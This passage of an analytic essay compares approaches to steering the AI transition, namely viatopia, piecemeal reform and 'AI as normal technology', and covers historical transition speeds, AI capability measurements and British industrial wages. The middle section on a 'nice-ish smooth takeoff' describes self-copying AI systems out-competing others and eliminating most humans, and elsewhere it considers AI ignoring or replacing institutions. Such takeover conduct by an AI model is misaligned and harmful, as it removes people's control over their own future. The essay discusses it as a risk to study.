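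Teslo complains that the people building these machines have no definite idea of what they want from them. She does not object to thinking about the end state, and would have expected a clearer account of a future that is supposed to justify such risks. Deferral postpones the question of what that future should be, so someone could reject deferral because they want more planning for the end state.

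### How long, and how reversible

As with Kinder's messy middle, much depends on how long the transition lasts, which is partly a matter of choice. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* describes an approach in which developers build human-level AI, use it to help solve the world's major problems, and hold off on superintelligence in the meantime. That would deliberately prolong the period that Dickens considers too short to plan for. His own first future allows for something similar, since people might stop AI development after AI had already replaced much office work.

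It also matters whether people, or their machines, can later undo what was done during the transition. Even a very short transition could be decisive if somebody used it to seize a country, while a long one might have little effect on the end state if people kept correcting their mistakes. A charity that skips its AI workshops in 2027 can hold them in 2028, or save the money if AI no longer needs skilled users by then. But if a country fails to limit who can command an automated army, it may not be able to fix that later.

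## The cases for an intermediate goal and for piecemeal reform

MacAskill doesn't want to plan from the end state, because people have a poor record of describing perfect societies. Philosophers and novelists since Plato have designed utopias that now look more like nightmares, and he expects our descendants to feel the same about ours. But he thinks a society with no goal would end up wherever markets and rivalry between states took it.

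He proposes aiming instead for a *viatopia*, which he translates as "by way of this place". In Forethought's account, people can often recognise a good stopping place without knowing their final destination. A teenager with no career in mind can still get a good education, and lost hikers can climb to higher ground before they choose a direction.

### What a good position would include

MacAskill adapts an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who wanted principles of justice that people could accept without first agreeing on how to live. Rawls therefore looked for "primary goods", which a rational person wants whatever else they want. A future priest and a future racing driver both benefit from health, freedom of thought and some money.

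MacAskill asks what a society would want whatever it later chose to become. He suggests wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to trade and to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction. People should keep many futures open and have the ability and motivation to reflect on their values. Public debate should let better arguments win over time, and decisions should give people as much as possible of what they value. The arrangement should also be hard to overturn. He describes the list as provisional.

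A note in the newsletter version of the essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, gives a stricter definition. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go from today. If that outcome is worth 100 and extinction 0, a viatopia needs an expected value of at least 50. A society with a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 90, and otherwise extinction, has an expected value of 54 and qualifies, but a society certain of a peaceful, comfortable future worth 30 does not.

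By this arithmetic, a society that would reach the best feasible outcome if a coin landed heads, and die out if it landed tails, scores exactly 50. It therefore qualifies, even though it fails MacAskill's own condition of very low catastrophic risk. For people who doubt that anyone can put such numbers on outcomes, he offers another version, which requires a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. This version excludes the coin-toss society and is closer to what most people would mean by a good position.

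Ord and MacAskill earlier promoted a more specific idea, the "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from calamity, then take its time to debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be like. MacAskill now treats this as one of several possible viatopias. He also no longer assumes that it must be long, since superintelligence could do a lot of thinking quickly.

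Another candidate is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their own ideals, anyone may leave, and no community can impose its ideal on the rest. Nozick's communities could act on their ideals at once, whereas people in a long reflection would presumably put off irreversible choices until they had debated further. A government that adopted viatopia as its goal would still have to choose between the long reflection and the meta-utopia.

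### Popper's objection to blueprints

While MacAskill worries that utopians will choose the wrong ideal, Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that even reformers with the right ideal would be unable to learn from their mistakes. His targets in the book included Plato and Marx.

Suppose a government changes only its unemployment insurance, and poverty rises. Officials can suspect the new rules, adjust them and see whether poverty falls. If the government had redesigned property, schools, courts and farming together, nobody could tell which change had made people poorer. A total redesign also hurts so many people that its leaders must learn to ignore complaints, so they lose their best source of information about what has gone wrong. The redesign may also take longer than a lifetime, and if the next generation of leaders wants a different society, people will have made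 the early sacrifices for nothing.

Popper therefore wanted reformers to change one institution at a time, starting with the worst evils. He thought people could more easily agree that an existing evil was intolerable than agree on what an ideal society would look like. The technology writer Kevin Kelly later coined the word "protopia" for a society that gets slightly better each year. In Kelly's view, new technologies create almost as many problems as they solve, but the small net gain adds up.

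Viatopia avoids part of Popper's objection, because it doesn't require anyone to redesign everything at once. But a minister trying to reduce infant mortality could check the figures after five years, while it is much less clear what figures would show by then that a policy of keeping humanity's options open had failed.

MacAskill likens piecemeal reform to a hill-climbing algorithm, a search method that takes any small step upwards. Such a method can get stuck on a low hill because reaching a higher one would mean going down first. In the same way, piecemeal reform could miss a much better society if getting there would make things worse for a while. Popper could have answered that reformers can tell whether a small change improves things but can only guess which distant society would be best.

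### AI as normal technology

The best-known application of this outlook to AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, and they expect people to stay in control of it. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

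*AI as Normal Technology* also limits how far ahead it tries to look. The version published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like, but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

Kapoor and Narayanan base their policy on the fact that experts disagree about AI and will probably go on disagreeing. Compromise is difficult because a measure that helps in one future can do harm in another. For example, releasing models that anyone can download spreads power more widely and helps people defend themselves if AI is a normal technology, but could put superintelligence beyond anyone's control if it is coming. Kapoor and Narayanan also distrust calculations based on the probability of catastrophe. An insurer can price car accidents because there have been many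 of them, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but there is no record of AI catastrophes and no precise model for calculating their probability.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer policies that do some good, or at least no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. They call this general approach *resilience*, which the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A resilient government acts in advance, mainly to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For instance, it might hire technical experts, protect whistleblowers, support a free press and require companies to report accidents. Kapoor and Narayanan think such steps would help whatever AI becomes. More cautiously, they also favour downloadable models and several competing regulators, but they admit that both could make a superintelligence harder to control.

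They reject *nonproliferation*, meaning attempts to confine powerful AI to a few organisations through licences or bans. The knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread, and the cost of building a given system keeps falling. If everyone relied on a few approved models, a flaw in one of them could also affect thousands of products, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s.

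### How the thesis has changed

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in their newsletter of the same name. They regretted not making clear that resilience is meant for slow, diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. They also gave an example of how hard it is to predict a society. In 2021 Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecast the next five years of AI. His technical predictions were remarkably accurate, but he mostly got the direction of social effects wrong, as he later conceded. Popper would have expected this result, though one forecaster's record doesn't prove much.

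In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) accepted that AI's economic effects so far looked normal, but argued that its dangers didn't, because even its developers can't foresee what a new system will be able to do. He thought this could justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They point out that programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and that defenders have used them to make software safer. They acknowledge that this was painful, and that in the internet's early years fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default,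 and they worry about hospitals, schools and power grids with weak defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience needs a kind of government that the United States is not very good at. Congress would have to pass laws and provide money, and many agencies would have to cooperate, whereas a president could restrict AI companies alone. This is a serious difficulty for piecemeal reform, which depends on somebody noticing problems and fixing them. Kapoor and Narayanan want to repair ordinary policymaking rather than bypass it, but it isn't clear that the repair would be finished in time.

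Their position also depends on there being no sudden break in AI progress. In a note to the 2025 guide, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still called the framework correct unless such a discontinuity arrives, and explained why he wasn't very worried about one. Kokotajlo and his colleagues are much more worried. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they dispute the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people could keep AI safe by controlling it without aligning it.

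### Too many urgent problems

MacAskill objects to piecemeal reform mainly because it gives no way to rank several enormous problems that arrive together. In the same year, a prime minister might have to deal with mass layoffs, a new way to make pathogens, a plan for an automated army and a campaign for the rights of AI systems. The layoffs would probably be the most visible problem and lose the government the most votes, but a mistake over the army would be harder to undo.

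Someone aiming for viatopia can at least roughly rank the layoffs and the army by how much each threatens society's ability to steer, and would deal with the army first. Popper's advice to tackle the most urgent evil doesn't settle the choice, since the two are urgent in different senses. Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for robust policies helps to rule out reckless measures but doesn't determine which safe measure to fund first.

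People disagree about what good steering requires. Keeping options open means deciding which ones to keep, and a campaigner who regards factory farming as an atrocity wants to close that option for good, while a farmer doesn't. Letting the better arguments win requires agreement on which arguments are better, and the losing side seldom accepts that its argument was worse. Also, the more firmly a society protects its arrangements from being overturned, the harder it becomes to correct mistakes in them.

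One reader of MacAskill's essay objected to the word "we", arguing that if humanity could hold a productive discussion about where it wanted to go, it would already have done so. MacAskill could fairly reply that agreeing on a waystation is easier than agreeing on a destination, since nearly everyone wants to avoid a nuclear war, whatever they hope to do afterwards. That reply works well for catastrophic risk but less well for other items on his list, such as abundance, which some religious communities would distrust.

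Another reader wondered whether society should remain a viatopia forever, always open to finding that its latest vision was too narrow. This would guard against a permanent mistake, but society would also miss the best futures if they require irreversible commitments.

Piecemeal reformers also have to make contested judgements. Kapoor and Narayanan want to protect "equitable labor markets", but a trade union and an employers' federation would disagree about what that means. Still, a dispute over a labour law ends in a particular law whose effects both sides can observe, while a dispute over humanity's options may never produce anything so definite.

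### A cure that carries a danger

MacAskill's example of a choice that piecemeal reform can't settle is whether to accelerate AI, for the sake of cures and abundance, or to slow down and invest in wisdom, security and coordination. Suppose a technology will prevent 5 million deaths a year once it is ready, and going slowly would delay it by five years. Then 25 million people would die because of the delay. Suppose also that the technology might kill everyone, and that going slowly would make this less likely.

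With 8 billion people alive, the delay breaks even if it reduces the chance of extinction by about 0.3 percentage points, since 0.3 per cent of 8 billion is roughly 25 million. This counts only people now living, but an advocate of viatopia would also count the future that extinction would destroy. If that future were worth a thousand times as much as everyone alive today, a reduction of about three in a million would be enough.

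This argument for going slowly depends on detecting a change in risk of three in a million, which nobody can do. A delay might even raise the risk by that amount, for example by letting a more reckless developer take the lead. Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint about ungrounded probabilities is therefore strongest where the calculation seems most decisive.

MacAskill's list includes both scientific progress and low catastrophic risk, so it doesn't settle the matter without calculations, but it does suggest some useful questions. People can end a delay early if it proves pointless, but they can't reverse an extinction. However, the deaths of people waiting for a cure are also irreversible, and a delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time. If nobody improved security or reached an agreement during a five-year delay, it would lead to 25 million deaths with no benefit.

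Piecemeal reformers would probably refuse to set one speed for the whole technology. They could help hospitals adopt cures quickly while guarding the steps needed to turn the same knowledge into a weapon. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends screening synthetic biology orders more closely, tracking dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps by attempting the misuse themselves. These precautions would also work against terrorists who don't use AI.

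This approach is appealing when a danger has to pass through a laboratory or a supplier, but weaker when attackers can use a new system immediately and the defences take years to build. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access might help in the short run. But they think restrictions can gain only a few months, because downloadable models are so close behind the best ones.

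MacAskill's approach and that of Kapoor and Narayanan could therefore both support a delay of several months to strengthen defences, but they would differ on a delay of five years. Enforcing the longer delay would require governments to control which models companies release and perhaps what researchers publish, and Kapoor and Narayanan fear that such powers would become permanent. MacAskill would have reason to worry about that too, since a state with those powers could close off many possible futures.

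### Whether muddling through can last

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* raises the possibility that piecemeal reform could work well for years during the transition and still end in disaster. Its scenario is optimistic in many ways: early superhuman AI is fairly kind, defensive technology works, no single power takes over, and Earth is a protected zone. But nobody fully solves alignment, so nobody can safely turn to much greater intelligence for help.

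The problem is competition among minds that can copy and modify themselves. Imagine two groups of AI systems that start with equal resources. One puts everything into expansion and doubles its holdings each round. The other spends a tenth of its resources each round on things it cares about, such as preserving Earth, and so grows by only 80 per cent. After 20 rounds, the expanders have about eight times as much. Once the solar system has no unclaimed resources left, the expanders can grow further only by taking what others hold.

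A single group could begin this process, and it might not take long with machines that think hundreds of times faster than people. The essayist guesses that most biological humans would be gone 10 to 80 years after such a smooth start, and considers the upper figure very unrealistic. The only protection would be a permanent safeguard that could restrain the expanders without halting everything else.

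The argument depends on a long chain of assumptions, and the essayist admits to being very uncertain. One commenter notes that a group able to defend its own region of space against any attacker would survive being outgrown, though it would lose the rest of the universe. Superintelligent systems might also foresee the danger and agree to prevent it. The essayist thinks they probably would, but fears that they could act too late.

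Another commenter defends muddling through by imagining someone in 1712 who sees an early steam engine and realises that it will change the world. This person might foresee steam-powered mills and ships, but not nuclear weapons or the internet. Any detailed plan for a permanently good future would have failed, and a drastic one would probably have made things worse. The commenter also fears that a safeguard powerful enough to police everyone would belong to whoever holds power now, and that nobody could ever escape it, but doesn't claim that muddling through is likely to succeed.

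The essayist concedes much of this, accepting that people might muddle through until they work out how to build lasting safeguards, and has no plan that avoids muddling entirely. The remaining objection is that piecemeal reform works only while somebody can still carry it out. Popper had a similar condition for human societies, valuing democracy because it lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed. Nobody yet knows what would make this possible with rulers that can copy themselves.

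## How long technological transitions last

Piecemeal reform takes time, because reformers have to see what one change has done before they try the next. If a transition lasts for decades, a government can pass a bad law, notice the damage and pass a better one, but in a two-year transition it may get only one attempt. Much of the disagreement between Dickens and Kinder also depends on how long the transition lasts.

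### Steam and electricity

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. As Roots of Progress' *big tech transitions are slow* points out, an observer who guessed then that engines would one day drive factories, ships and carriages and put horses out of work would have been right, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a hundred to move ships and trains.

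Much of the delay came from the steam engine itself. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited a pump but not a mill, so the best way to run a factory with it was to pump water upstream, which then turned a water wheel. It also burned so much fuel that it was hardly worth using away from a coal mine. James Watt's engines were more efficient and could turn machinery smoothly, but they were too heavy for a locomotive. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, where heavy machinery damaged the soil, so farmers had to wait for the internal combustion engine.

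The number of horses rose for a long time after the railways arrived, because goods carried by train between towns still had to be taken to and from the station. The American agricultural census of 1860 noted the increase. Anyone counting horses that year would have thought the prediction that steam would replace them was failing.

Steam took even longer to show up in economic statistics. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its gains came only after 1830, because the industries that used it early were a small part of the economy (Kishtainy, *A New Industrial Revolution?*, 2025). Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) estimates that steam supplied about a fifth of Britain's industrial power in 1800, a little under half in 1830 and about nine-tenths in 1870. Measurable gains therefore came almost 120 years after Newcomen's engine, or about 60 years after Watt's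 patent of 1769.

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economist Paul David, is the best-known account of electrification. Power companies opened the first central stations in London and New York in the early 1880s. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half in about 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged only after that.

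David attributes the delay to how factories were laid out. A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning a long shaft under the ceiling, with belts running from the shaft to every machine. Owners had to arrange the machines along the shaft, regardless of the order of the work. At first, many of them replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines to suit the flow of work, put up cheaper single-storey buildings, and repair one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and few owners would demolish one that still made money. The first industries to electrify were growing ones, such as tobacco and electrical machinery, which were building new plants anyway.

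David was really writing about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and David thought this might be the same delay. American productivity growth did pick up from about 1995, roughly 25 years after the first microprocessor. Kishtainy suggests that AI's effects could come even faster.

These lags have been getting shorter, but three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and the choice of starting date can change any of the lags by decades. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, the surge in productivity from AI would come in the early 2060s if AI followed electricity, or in the late 2040s if it followed computing.

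Extending a curve upwards can be just as misleading. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed how quickly coal output was doubling, and he later predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) tells this story and argues that disputes about AI's future depend less on technical facts than on people's views of history, such as which time frame they use and whether they think progress accelerates indefinitely.

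### Where the delay comes from

The length of past delays is less informative than the reasons for them, since AI might remove some of the reasons.

Technological transitions take time partly because an invention seldom works alone. An electric motor was no use to a factory without a power station, cables and an affordable tariff. An AI agent in a hospital needs access to patient records, which may be spread over several incompatible systems. AI can write the software to connect them, so it could shorten this delay considerably. It can do less to speed up the construction of the data centres and power lines it depends on, which need planning permission, transformers and builders.

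Firms also have to reorganise. If AI drafts a contract in a minute but a partner still takes two days to read it, the client waits almost as long as before. To gain more, the firm has to decide which contracts need a partner at all, who is liable for mistakes, and how to charge for work that no longer takes hours. AI can propose answers, but the people who would have to accept them may lose income or status as a result. New firms have no such people to persuade, so they may change faster than established ones, much as new factories did with electricity.

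People also need time to learn new skills. AI may shorten this delay the most, because it can teach its own users, and Dickens's example of chatbot prompts suggests that users have less to learn each year. Learning when not to trust AI probably takes longer. A senior lawyer can spot a bad clause after years of drafting clauses, and a profession that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of people with that experience.

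Regulators may want evidence that takes time to collect. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. AI could choose better drugs to test, so fewer trials fail, and it could write most of the application for approval. It might also predict a trial's result by simulation, but a cautious regulator would first want to see many such predictions confirmed by real trials.

Old equipment also goes on working. Suppose a machine that a firm has already paid for costs £100 a year to run, while a new one would cost £60 to run plus £50 in repayments. A firm starting from scratch would choose the new machine, but this firm saves £10 a year by keeping the old one until it wears out. If the new machine cost only £20 to run, its total cost would be £70 a year, and the firm would scrap the old one at once.

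This last delay could be much shorter for AI in offices than it was for electric motors. AI there competes mainly with salaries, which a firm can stop paying after a notice period, whereas David's factory owners had spent money on buildings and couldn't recover it. The delay should still be long wherever AI needs new equipment to be useful. An airline whose aircraft will last another twenty years won't replace them just to get ones that robots can load.

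### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will overcome most of these delays, at least in research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that once AI can match human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will more likely than not happen in less than ten years, unless people agree to slow down.

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. In early 2025, the cost of running AI of a given ability was falling about tenfold each year, and the computing power available to run it was growing about 2.5 times, enough together to run about 25 times as many copies each year. This growth hardly matters while AI contributes little to research, but once AI contributes as much as humans do, total research effort would start to grow at close to AI's rate.

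Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first and people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade, or nearly double every year, to produce a century's progress. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold every year, or about 10 million-fold over the decade. They raise the requirement to about 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment that can't expand as fast as the thinking behind the research, but the effort in the scenario is still a thousand times more than required.

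The apparently enormous margin is sensitive to the yearly rate. If effort doubled each year, it would grow about 1,000-fold in a decade, which is enough for the simple estimate but not for the more cautious one. The calculation also treats computing power as equivalent to researchers. If ten million copies of a system all overlooked the same flaw in an experiment, they would be worth far less than ten million scientists. MacAskill and Moorhouse could reply that the copies would also get cleverer, which their basic figure leaves out.

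Their measure of progress is an average across fields, so a decade could contain a century's progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still, provided that subjects like mathematics and computer science moved fast enough. That is a reasonable way to measure knowledge, but the average could rise while patients waiting for new drugs might see no benefit. They expect laboratory subjects to speed up too, since AI could reanalyse old data, simulate some experiments and put vast effort into designing the rest. These methods would help materials research more than a five-year drug trial.

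### What current measurements show

The evidence that AI is getting better at research is strong. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then recent models could finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

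A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't always reflect the same improvement. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early progress less impressive, but not the progress since 2025, because difficulty rises more regularly with length among longer tasks.

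Long tasks are harder to measure. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November update added much longer tasks.

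The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has revised its views in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all now think that by some point in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, an AI company would probably rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

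The largest single influence on Lifland and colleagues' forecasts was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues had previously thought a speed-up of this size very unlikely so soon; even their most aggressive model gave it less than a 4 per cent chance. Such a surprise is a good reason both to change a forecast and to check the measurement, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Several of the forecasting methods also draw on data about Anthropic, so their agreement on 2027 or 2028 is weaker support than if they were independent.

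Research can speed up less than the individual tasks within it. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. But someone who finishes the programming in half the time may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts that overall progress will lag behind the growth in the company's researchers' code and experiments because of bottlenecks like this.

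AI does less well on ordinary work than on tests. In November, OpenAI released data on agents in its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares such company data with projections from benchmarks. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected task horizons are 33 times longer than those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than Google's. He projects horizons by converting scores on a general index of AI ability into task lengths, so the conversion may cause some of the gap. He also considers the objections that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

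AI models are weakest at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked some models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

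But performance on real work can also improve very fast. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent. Freelance projects suit AI better than most jobs do because they come with written instructions and a clear end, but this was already true in 2025, so it does not explain the improvement.

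### From a capable model to a changed workplace

Kapoor and Narayanan could accept many of these results and still expect the economic transformation to take decades. They distinguish three stages: researchers invent better AI methods, developers build products that use them, and people and firms adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a laboratory breakthrough doesn't make the later stages quick.

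At least half of workers already use AI in their jobs, so adoption has seemed quick, but counting users can exaggerate how much has changed. A manager who has a chatbot polish one email a week counts as a user, as does an OpenAI researcher whose coding agents use as much as $23,000 of computing a day. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a survey from August 2024 in which about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The figures must be much higher by now.

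Kinder's airport shows how uneven adoption could be. AI could take over staff rosters and many passenger enquiries within months. Replacing the baggage loaders would take longer, because the airport would need robots that can pack awkward bags into a cramped hold, and safety regulators would have to approve them. The terminal and the planes were designed for human workers, much as factories were once arranged around a central drive shaft. One airport can't redesign the hold alone, because other airports have to unload the same planes. The wheelchair attendant's job could also be slow to automate, because it includes lifting and calming people, and a mistake could injure someone.

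Robots may improve faster than Kinder expects. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person, but note that surgical robots under human control can already be gentler than hands. They expect AI to provide the control that general-purpose robots lack, and mass production to make them cheaper, as it did for solar panels, whose price has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976. That fall took nearly fifty years, but robots could get cheaper much more quickly if they built one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first ones.

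### Why fast AI need not mean a short transition

A transition to AI has three stages, which can take very different amounts of time. AI becomes able to do a job, employers start using it for that job, and laws, schools and courts adjust. For example, a transition might once have taken forty years, with ten for improving the technology, fifteen for adoption and fifteen for institutional adjustment. If AI makes the technology improve ten times faster and halves the time for adoption, but institutions change no faster, the total falls to 23.5 years. Perfecting the technology overnight would save only one more year. In reality the stages overlap, which shortens the total, but the transition still can't be shorter than its slowest stage.

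Some institutions have fixed schedules. An American who starts law school in 2026 will graduate in 2029, whatever happens to legal work in between, and a government elected for four years may have no plan for something that hardly came up in the campaign. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who make the case for very rapid progress, expect this problem. They compare faster technology with unchanged people to ordinary progress in a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also imagine the past century happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and far riskier course.

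Rapid progress could even prolong the adjustment. If the length of tasks AI agents can handle kept growing tenfold a year, a law on agents that took three years to pass would take effect when they could handle tasks a thousand times longer than when drafting began. Legislators would have to start again, and society could go a long time without a settled order.

Dickens might answer that superintelligence would end the transition before laws could adapt. Whoever controlled it, or the AI itself, could replace or ignore existing institutions. This is a serious possibility, and the historical cases can't rule it out because none of the technologies involved could have governed a country. Forecasts of a transition lasting decades therefore assume that people keep enough control for their institutions to still matter.

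Better evidence could help separate the three durations. For AI's abilities, the most useful test would be real work that companies choose in advance and grade as strictly as their staff's work, with results that outsiders can inspect. For adoption, researchers could measure how many hours of work people hand over to AI without checking the result, and whether new firms built around AI are taking customers from older ones. For institutions, they could measure the time from the first serious harm to an enforced rule, or whether drug approvals rise with the number of promising drugs.

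The economist William Nordhaus tested whether the wider economy shows signs of an approaching singularity, in which machines improve themselves and growth accelerates without limit. He found most of the conditions far from met, as Kishtainy reports. His tests predate today's models, so they would be worth repeating. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, but output per hour and drug approvals are still on their old trends in 2030, AI will have advanced quickly while the economy and its institutions changed slowly. If output per hour instead leaps within a year or two of the first AI that can do all office work, delays like those David found in factories will have mattered much less this time.

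## Who gained and who lost in past transitions

A transition that takes decades gives governments time to correct their mistakes, but it can also last the whole working life of someone whose trade is disappearing. Manheim's two main examples of such harm are farming and industrialisation. The evidence about early farmers comes mostly from their bones. British industrialisation left wage books, tax returns and parliamentary inquiries, but economic historians still disagree about how far ordinary workers shared in the gains.

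### Sixty years of slow wages

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described an England in which industrialists grew rich while their workers stayed poor. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) is the best-known statistical version of his complaint. It compares output per worker with the real wage, meaning pay adjusted for changes in prices. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the real wage by only 12 per cent. Within that period, from 1800 to 1830, the real wage didn't grow at all, while output per worker grew by about 0.6 per cent a year. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent, so wages made up more than half of what they had lost relative to output.

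Economists of the time also expected wages to stagnate. Thomas Malthus thought a growing population would absorb any gains, and Karl Marx thought machines would reduce the need for workers. Others have since blamed bad luck, such as poor harvests, the wars with Napoleon, and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen attributes the stagnation to a shortage of capital, which includes machines as well as the houses, streets and canals that an industrial town needs.

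In Allen's model, better technology makes each worker count for more, which has the same effect as adding workers who all need equipment. British employers could not easily use more workers in place of equipment. Allen measures this with the *elasticity of substitution* between capital and labour, which he puts at about 0.2 for 1810. If the elasticity were 1, making capital 1 per cent scarcer relative to labour would raise its relative price by 1 per cent, and its owners' share of income wouldn't change. At 0.2, the relative price rises by about 5 per cent, so the owners' share grows.

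Technical progress sped up after 1800. In Allen's figures, the return on capital rose from about 10 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent by the mid-nineteenth, and profits rose from about a fifth of national income to more than two-fifths.

The same process eventually closed the gap. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so the money for investment came from capitalists and landlords. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, and landlords saved a smaller share of their rents. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6 per cent of national income in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and from then on wages rose with productivity.

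Allen reran the model with parts of the history removed. Without the faster technical progress, there was no growth and no rise in inequality. When he removed population growth instead, wages kept up with output almost throughout. But the British population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly, so he concludes that population growth was necessary for the pause but couldn't have caused it alone.

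He also concludes that wages could not have kept pace with productivity, because owners would not invest enough until they received more of the income. That conclusion depends on who does the saving. He estimates that capitalists invested only about four shillings of each extra pound of profit. A government that had taxed away that pound and spent it all on housing and drains could have built more with less sacrifice from workers. No British government of the period was likely to try this, so the pause in wage growth may have had as much to do with politics as with technology.

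### The price of bread and the price of cloth

In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2022) agrees that output per worker grew faster than the buying power of wages, but he finds that labour's share of national income changed little.
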